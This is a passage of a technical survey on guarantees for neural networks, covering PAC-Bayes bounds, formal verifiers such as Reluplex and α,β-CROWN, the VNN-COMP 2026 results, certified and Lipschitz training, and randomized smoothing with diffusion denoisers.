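Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled data can be scarce, and that a PAC-Bayes bound lets a developer use every case for both training and certification. They compared the two approaches while varying how much data they held out. On Egida, which has only 792 cases, the PAC-Bayes bound was up to 27 points tighter when they held out very little. The test-set bound became tighter once they held out about 10% of the data on the two smallest benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds never differed by more than 3 points. The PAC-Bayes bound therefore has a practical advantage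 only on small datasets where the developer can hold out less than about 10% of the cases.

They also reply that a test-set bound does not explain anything. It depends only on the number of test cases and the errors among them, so a simple network and a complex one that make the same number of errors get the same bound. A bound based on code length can connect good performance to a property of what the network has learned. For example, Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the code grew faster, and the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data. The bound thus predicted, without any test data, that further passes would lead to overfitting.

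This is an advantage, but the explanation covers only networks with short codes. The LoRA judges also perform well on new cases, and their bounds of 100% do not explain why. Code length was no better than held-out error as a guide to accuracy. When Lamb and colleagues chose among compressed judges by the tightest bound, the average test error was 21.7%, compared with 20.9% when they chose by error on held-out data.

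## Proving properties of a trained network

The guarantees so far all treat something as random, such as the calibration cases or the training sample. But a trained network is a fixed function, so researchers in program verification try to prove theorems about it, as they would for other software. Such a theorem holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that an attacker picks, and requires no assumption about where the data come from. Guy Katz, Zico Kolter, Huan Zhang and Martin Vechev helped develop this approach.

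A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It then reports that the property holds, returns an input whose output violates it, or stops without an answer.

### The local robustness property

Suppose a classifier gives the photograph x the label y, and f_k(x) is its score for class k before the softmax. The network is robust at x with radius ε if

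f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) > 0 for every other class k and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

The difference on the left is the margin over class k. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 steps.

An attack searches for a changed photograph with a low margin. If it finds one with a negative margin, the network is not robust at x, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust there. A verifier instead computes a number that the margin can't fall below. If this number is positive for every other class, the photograph has a certificate.

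The set of inputs can have other shapes. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, describe sets in which an attacker may change a few pixels arbitrarily, cover one patch of the image or rotate the image slightly. The property can also concern tasks other than classification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, predict power flows in an electricity grid and keep a simulated drone stable.

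### Collision avoidance and Reluplex

In 2017 Katz and colleagues published a verifier called Reluplex and tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

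These networks have 300 ReLUs each. In any region where every ReLU's input stays on one side of zero, the network is linear, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can decide the property. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off", or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. To avoid listing them, Reluplex first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, even if some ReLU outputs don't match their inputs, and then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

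The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks, and three verifiers completed them all. They proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the prototypes failed about a quarter of the checks.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always decided quickly whether one exists could be adapted to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

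The standard argument turns the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) for the variables satisfies them all. The neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting the values of all such neurons from 1 gives the network's first output, which equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. The second output is the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all variables. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so this output is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0.

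The competition has 100 networks of this type, with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, which may be rare in practice. However, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that adding random noise to the weights does not make the problem easy.

Some results go further and state how much time verification must take. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study the simplest exact method, which checks every linear piece of the network. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each can have roughly n^(hd) pieces, or about 10⁵¹ for an ACAS Xu network. They conclude that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes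 exponential time.

An OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in their blog post "The Exponential Time Refutation". The lower bounds on running time relied on the hypothesis, so they are no longer justified. The NP-completeness result does not depend on it and still holds. Froese and colleagues also prove that verification is W[1]-hard, which suggests that the number of inputs must appear in the exponent of n. That interpretation assumes a weaker conjecture, which the hypothesis implies (Bläsius, lecture slides, *Parameterized Algorithms*) but which may be true even though the hypothesis is false.

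The refutation does not provide a faster verifier either. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time for n variables as roughly exp(n/√log n). If we ignore constants, the divisor √log n is 2 for about 55 variables and reaches 4 only at about nine million. Translating a network into 3-SAT also adds many variables, which could easily cancel this small gain.

### Three ways to bound ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

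Practical verifiers begin with bounds that are quick to compute but may be loose. A tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows where the looseness comes from. Its two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x), and its output y is the first neuron minus the second, so y is always 0.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. If two neurons receive the same input x and each lies between 0 and 1, the method calculates that their difference lies between −1 and 1, because it ignores that both values depend on the same x.

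A linear relaxation keeps some of this information. Between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises to 1. The straight line (x + 1)/2 joins its two ends and lies above it everywhere else. The relaxation allows each neuron to take any value between the ReLU and this line, but both neurons must use the same x. Their largest difference occurs at x = 0, where one neuron can be ½ and the other 0. This puts y between −½ and ½, the tightest range any linear relaxation of the separate neurons can give.

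Splitting the input at zero gives the exact answer. If x is negative, both neurons are 0. If x is positive, both equal x, and the linear expression x − x is 0. Interval arithmetic alone would not be enough, because it still puts y between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1.

The errors add up in a large network. If 1,000 such pairs with separate inputs feed into one margin, the relaxation lowers the bound on that margin by 500, although the pairs actually contribute zero. A true margin of 3 would then be impossible to prove without splitting. Das and colleagues explain that the imprecision comes mainly from unstable neurons, whose inputs may be positive or negative within the set. A stable neuron is linear throughout the set, so it needs no relaxation.

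### Linear bound propagation

Finding the best relaxation exactly means solving a large optimization problem. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, is faster because it uses only two lines per unstable neuron. For the tiny network, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line can be αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. The output is then at most

(x + 1)/2 − αx

and the largest value of this expression between −1 and 1 is ½ + |½ − α|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic, but a slope of ½ gives the best linear bound, ½. A later version called α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Any slope in the allowed range gives a true bound, so an imperfect search can only make the bound looser.

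In a deep network, CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards. The margin is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. The program replaces each neuron with its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, or with its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the neurons of the layer before. After repeating this for every layer, the program has a bound in terms of the colour values:

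margin ≥ c₁x′₁ + c₂x′₂ + … + b

The lowest value of the right-hand side within radius ε is its value at the original photograph minus ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …). If this is positive, the proof is complete.

Vechev's group developed a similar method, DeepPoly, from abstract interpretation, a technique for analyzing ordinary programs. Such methods are sound (anything they prove is true) but incomplete (they may fail to prove a true property).

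### Branch-and-bound

Verifiers make these methods complete by splitting the problem into cases:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this case is proved.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample and stop if there is one.
3. Choose an unstable neuron and create two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The neuron is linear in both.
4. Repeat the procedure for each case until no unproved cases remain or time runs out.

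With k unstable neurons there may be 2ᵏ cases, but the program can often prove a case long before splitting every neuron. For networks with only a few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, splitting the input ranges often works better.

The bound for a case should use the condition that defines the case. In the tiny network, suppose the first neuron is active, so x ≥ 0 and y = x − ReLU(x). The upper line for the second neuron gives y ≥ (x − 1)/2. If the program ignores the condition and lets x fall to −1, this bound is −1. But βx can't be negative for any β ≥ 0 in this case, so subtracting it from the bound leaves a valid lower bound. With β = ½, the bound becomes (x − 1)/2 − x/2, which is −½ for every x. β-CROWN, which Kolter and Zhang helped develop, chooses multipliers like β automatically and processes many cases at once on a graphics chip. The combined program, α,β-CROWN,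 won the 2026 competition.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on both the function it computes and how its weights represent that function. A tool called ReluSplitter replaces stable neurons with unstable ones without changing the network's output. It can do this because z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) for any numbers z and t. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 competition problems based on this tool, but a verifier called Bright, which also uses bound propagation and splitting, solved only 82.

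A verifier can save work by reusing parts of a proof if it has to check many similar cases, such as every set of pixels that an attacker might change. Das and colleagues found that this helps only if mostly the same neurons are stable in each case. Their own reuse method was on average only 1.13 times as fast as an earlier one.

### Training a network to be provable

Branch-and-bound rarely succeeds on networks whose developers did not plan for it. Adversarial training, the usual defence against attacks, looks for a harmful change to each training photograph and trains the network on the changed version. This makes attacks less successful but leaves too many unstable neurons for a proof.

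Certified training instead computes bounds on the scores during training and lowers the loss for the worst scores they allow. Interval arithmetic, the loosest method, works better for this than tighter relaxations. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to interval bounds varying more smoothly as the weights change. The best recent methods combine the interval bound with the loss under attack.

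Keeping the intervals narrow costs the network some accuracy. If a neuron has 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.01, its interval can be ten times as wide as those of its inputs, and after six such layers the intervals can be a million times as wide. Training has to limit this growth, which restricts the functions the network can learn.

De Palma compared adversarially trained networks with certified networks that learned partly by imitating them. The table shows the share of test photographs that each network classified correctly, the share it still classified correctly under a strong set of attacks, and the share with a certificate.

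| Photographs and radius | Training | Correct | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

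The last column covers only the first 500 test photographs, which is why one certified figure is slightly higher than the figure under attack. At 8/255, certified training lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points and made the network slightly easier to attack, but it nearly eliminated the uncertainty about robust accuracy. The certified network's true robust accuracy is about 36%, whereas the other network's could be anywhere from 0% to about 42%. At 2/255, imitation itself raised accuracy slightly, from 79.8% to 81.6%, and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%.

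Ladner and colleagues report similar results for a network produced by another certified training method. At 8/255, it classified 57.19% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly and had certificates for 35.49%. In experiments by Bazinet and colleagues, an ordinary network classified about 94% of the same photographs correctly.

Certified training does not make the proofs easy either. α,β-CROWN ran 60,000 checks on six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. The unfinished checks alone would take 35 days if run one after another. Most of them were on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. There, a wider network was more accurate than a narrower one (85.4% against 83.5%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier left 14.3% of checks unfinished on the wider network and 6.6% on the narrower one. If all of these had succeeded, the wider network would have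 had the higher certified accuracy, so the verifier may have been the limiting factor.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got none if it gave no answer. The best tool in each group scored 100, and the others scored proportionally. The table shows selected results. Its last column also includes counterexamples that a tool reported but did not supply.

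| Rank | Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Vibecheck is a verifier written by an AI system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the agent to create it over two months. It combines most of the known techniques, including interval and linear bounds, slope optimization and branch-and-bound on a graphics chip. It came far ahead of nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, although nnenum ran without a graphics chip. Writing a competitive verifier used to take a specialist team years, so this result suggests that the effort needed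 to build such tools is falling quickly.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. It still solved 46% of the competition's problems, so those problems did not require branch-and-bound. But even α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 problems drawn from the six certified networks, a sample chosen to include many checks that had already timed out.

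α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million weights, so size alone does not prevent a proof. However, some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change.

### When a verifier is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The organizers penalize a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so mistakes can go unnoticed.

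One group of 200 problems concerns small vision transformers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have used a better method, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The designers removed problems with easily found counterexamples and warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received full marks, though it gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

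Some tools do not aim for a proof. SobolBox tests many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", but SobolBox received credit for about 200 of them. NNV, which came fifth, can use conformal prediction for large networks, but this method gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

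Rounding causes subtler errors. Most verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore classify an input near the boundary between classes differently. A proof about the exact network may also not hold for the program that runs.

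Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that narrowly missed the stated conditions, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set. If its output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot show that another tool's proof is wrong.

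An attacker can exploit an unsound certifier. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Klas Leino and others. This certifier calculates an upper limit on how strongly the network can magnify a change in its input, called a Lipschitz bound, and certifies an input if the top class's score exceeds the others by a large enough margin. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next. This left the network's answers unchanged, but a bug made the calculated limit far too small. The certifier then counted 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a large radius. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Because of another bug, the certifier would certify an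 input at any radius if all classes had the same score.

### Problems with known answers

One way to find such errors is to construct problems whose answers are known in advance. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks that are robust by design. One of their constructions starts with the function

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

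which equals t for every x between a and b. Whatever network follows it receives the same value for all these inputs, so its answer can't change, however large and complicated it is. Another construction uses ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b larger than c. This is never negative, but a relaxation that treats the two neurons separately may give a negative bound, as it did for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). With these problems, Troxell and colleagues found several issues with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

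Testing a verifier on robust networks cannot reveal a false proof of robustness, because the conclusion is true even if the proof is flawed. SoundnessBench, a group of 60 competition problems, therefore contains counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it. α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer in the main track, even though its developers had proposed the benchmark. Vibecheck gave none but left seven problems unsolved.

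### Proofs that another program can check

Testing a verifier can find errors but can't show that none remain. It is more reliable to have the verifier write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Omri Isac, Katz and others described such a method in 2022. In each case of branch-and-bound, the verifier has to show that a set of linear inequalities has no solution, which it can do by listing multipliers that combine them into a contradiction. For example, suppose a counterexample would need a margin m of at most 0, while the bounds for this case give m ≥ x + 1 and x ≥ 0. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 1, which is false. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or slopes, so a bug in that part of the code cannot make the checker accept a false proof.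 But the proof can be very long because it needs multipliers for every case. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

Another option is to prove that the certifier is correct. Tobler and colleagues wrote theirs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking that a program meets its specification. Their specification includes the definition of robustness, and they used the tool to verify that the program issues a certificate only when that definition holds. The program uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, which rules out the rounding errors they found in the earlier certifier. They chose a certifier based on Lipschitz bounds partly because it is simple. Proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it, which they consider prohibitive for many more complex methods. Some floating-point issues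 remain in their version.

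## Networks built so that robustness is easy to prove

Certified training makes a network easier to verify, but a verifier still has to search for every proof. Researchers can instead design the classifier so that each certificate follows from a short formula. Some limit how strongly the network can react to any change in its input. Others leave the network unrestricted and take a vote among its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Both methods work on full-size photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

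Most of this work measures a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could move one value from black to full brightness, 100 values by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps each, 1,000 values by about 8 steps each, or all 150,528 values of a photograph by 0.66 of a step each. The per-value radius of 8/255 from the previous section allows changes of length up to 12 on a photograph of this size.

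### From a margin to a radius

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If an attacker changes a photograph by a length r, the list of class scores moves by a length of at most L·r. To change the answer, the attacker has to close the margin, the gap between the two highest scores. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the second by L·r/√2 each, which shrinks the margin by √2·L·r. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

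r < margin / (√2·L)

With L = 1, a cat score of 1.9 and a dog score of 1.2 give a certified radius of about 0.5. The scores come from one ordinary run of the network, and L is the same for every photograph, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

A large margin guarantees little robustness if L is large or unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

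### Why multiplying layer constants gives too much

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, but the product of its layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to compute. The constant is 1 for a ReLU, and for a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, it is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

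The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is mapped to the direction the next layer stretches most. This rarely happens in an ordinary network. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small.

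A tighter estimate would help only up to a point. Brau and colleagues note that ordinary training does nothing to keep the boundary between classes away from the photographs, so even the exact distance from a photograph to the boundary may be tiny.

### Layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. All its singular values are therefore 1, and a stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Dividing an ordinary weight matrix by its largest singular value would also give a constant of 1, but it would shrink the input in most other directions. Over many layers, this would erase most of the differences between inputs and most of the gradient used to adjust the early weights.

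The nonlinear functions between layers matter for the same reason. A ReLU discards all differences between negative numbers, so designers of Lipschitz networks prefer functions that lose less, such as sorting the numbers in pairs or taking absolute values.

A training step normally destroys orthogonality, because it adds an arbitrary small matrix to the weights. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid this by training an unrestricted matrix V and using it only to compute the layer's actual weights:

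W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This is a reflection whenever the columns of V are independent. For instance, if V is the single column (1, 1), W sends (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which has the same length. The formula needs no repeated steps. Earlier methods used them to approximate an orthogonal matrix, and stopping too soon could leave the constant above 1. For convolutions, which apply the same small pattern of weights at every position of an image, the program applies the formula separately to each frequency of the image. Lai and colleagues call the network BRONet.

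In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train the orthogonal matrix directly, but update it by rotation instead of addition. Each step multiplies the weights by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, which ensures that exp(A) is a rotation. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but for small steps the first few terms of its series are accurate enough. For a turn of 0.01 radians in a plane, I + A + A²/2 preserves lengths to about one part in a billion. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to keep errors from building up.

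LipNeXt also removes convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on a single grid of numbers, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its pattern has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore rotates the grids into new combinations, shifts a quarter of them by one position (up, down, left or right), and rotates them back. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer relate neighbouring positions. LipNeXt also omits attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form.

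The guarantee depends on the constant being 1. Brau and colleagues warn that the usual method for estimating a largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radii too large. They raise a similar concern about LipNeXt, which trains in low-precision arithmetic. If each of its 32 blocks stretched input changes by 0.1% more than assumed, the constant would be 1.03 and every radius would be about 3% too large. An analyst could check this after training by computing an upper limit on each layer's constant at higher precision.

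### Training for margin

An ordinary network can lower its loss by scaling up its scores, which is how Guo and colleagues explained overconfidence. Scaling doesn't improve robustness, because doubling all the scores doubles both the margin and the Lipschitz constant, L. A network with L = 1 can only increase its margin by moving the boundary between classes further from the training photographs. Proving robustness within a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, requires a margin of 0.2, and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41.

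The standard loss does too little to encourage a large lead for the correct class. A common remedy is to subtract a fixed offset, often √2·L times the desired radius, from the correct class's score during training. The loss then becomes small only when the correct class leads by more than the offset.

Demanding a large margin everywhere also fails. Lai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average margin loss that rises as the network's Rademacher complexity, its ability to match random labels, falls. A small Lipschitz constant keeps this complexity low, so the restriction that makes certificates cheap also limits how many photographs can have a wide margin. Their loss therefore spends less effort on photographs that already have one:

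loss = −T(1 − p)^β ln p

Here p is the softmax score of the correct class, computed after subtracting the offset and dividing the scores by a constant T. With β = 2, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.25 for a photograph with p = 0.5 and 0.01 for one with p = 0.9. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with the standard one. On ImageNet, the loss alone raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%.

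### Certified accuracy of BRONet and LipNeXt

The table shows the share of test photographs that each network classified correctly and the share with a correct, certified answer at three radii. "Generated" means that the training set also included artificial photographs from an image generator.

| Photographs | Network (weights) | Correct | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (68 million) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
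| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (256 million) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet (68 million) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt (512 million) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet (68 million) | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt (256 million) | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (86 million) | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
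| ImageNet, generated | BRONet (86 million) | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2 billion) | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It classified 41.0% of photographs correctly and certified 22.4%, while an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million weights certified 14.2%. No single LipNeXt model has both 57.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at this radius.

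Until recently, making Lipschitz networks larger brought little improvement, but LipNeXt did improve with size. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while extra depth stopped helping after 32 to 64 layers. However, doubling the weights from one to two billion added only 0.9 points at 36/255, and the larger model is just half a point ahead of a BRONet that has 23 times fewer weights but was trained with two million generated photographs. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on generated photographs for ImageNet, though on CIFAR-10 such photographs raised the 256-million-weight network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%.

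### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing puts no restriction on the network. To classify a photograph x, a program makes many copies, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The certificates apply to this new, smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it.

Mathias Lécuyer and others used the method for the first certificates on ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best possible radius. Suppose that, over all possible noise, the network gives the top answer with probability at least p_A and every other answer with probability at most p_B. The vote then has the same winner for every change shorter than

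R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. In practice, programs set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a top answer with 90% of the vote has a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and one with 99% has a radius of 1.16.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a full-size photograph has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius for a 90% vote. But random changes mostly cancel out, unlike those an attacker chooses.

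### Why the vote determines a radius

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. If an attacker changes the photograph by δ, the cloud moves by δ but keeps its shape. We know only that the network answers "cat" on 90% of the original cloud, and we want to find the smallest percentage of the moved cloud on which it could answer "cat".

Suppose an opponent designs the network and may place "dog" answers on 10% of the first cloud. To cover as much of the second cloud as possible, she places them where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. This ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so her best choice is to answer "dog" everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

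This reduces the problem to a single normal curve. The boundary lies 1.28σ from x, since 90% of the first cloud is on the near side. If x moves a distance r towards the boundary, the share of "cat" answers becomes Φ(1.28 − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the share is still 61%. It falls to one half when r = 1.28σ, which is the certified radius. Any other network that answers "cat" on 90% of the first cloud keeps at least as large a share of "cat" answers after the same move.

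A network could match the worst case, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The argument doesn't depend on the network's size, weights or training.

Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also limits a Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is the share of the vote for a class, then a change to x of length d changes Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by at most d/σ. This limit comes from the noise, so it holds however irregular the underlying network is.

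### Estimating the vote

No one can compute the vote over all possible noise, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its share of the vote. They compute a lower confidence limit for this share from the exact binomial distribution and use it as p_A. If the limit is not above one half, the program abstains. With a failure probability α of 0.001, the program certifies too large a radius for at most one photograph in 1,000 on average. This error arises only from the random noise the program draws, so the guarantee requires no assumption about where the photograph came from.

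The number of sampled copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the lower confidence limit on that answer's share is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The largest possible radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 4.3σ with a million. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the certified radius therefore can't exceed about 1.9, even if the classifier's true radius is infinite.

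Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which obscures the image and lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with noise of σ = 0.25 classified 67% of photographs correctly and had certificates at radius 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1, accuracy was only 44%, and 12% of photographs had certificates at radius 3.

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to call for 12% of photographs, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this by finding a change inside the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied. The program then abstains, which is safer than a wrong answer but may still be a problem for a vehicle that has to act.

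### Pretrained denoisers

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy photographs, so researchers had to train the first smoothed classifiers on them. In 2020 Hadi Salman and others instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a single network.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used diffusion models, which were already good denoisers. These models generate images and are trained to remove noise from photographs at many noise levels. The program selects the level that matches σ, has the model estimate the clean photograph in one step and passes the result to the classifier. Image generators normally take hundreds of small steps, but here a single step took less computation and was also more accurate, probably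 because further steps add made-up detail in place of what the noise had destroyed.

A diffusion model with 552 million weights and a classifier with 305 million, combined without any new training, certified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, up from the best earlier result of 57%. At radius 3, the combination certified 13.1%, below the 23.4% of an earlier method that trained its network to handle noise.

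A likely reason is that a denoiser makes larger mistakes when there is more noise, and the classifier was not trained on the resulting images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise whose removal most harms the classifier's predictions and trained the classifier on those images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 3 was 13% without this additional training, 22% after training on randomly chosen noise and 29% with their method. At radius 1, it was 54%, 59% and 64%, respectively.

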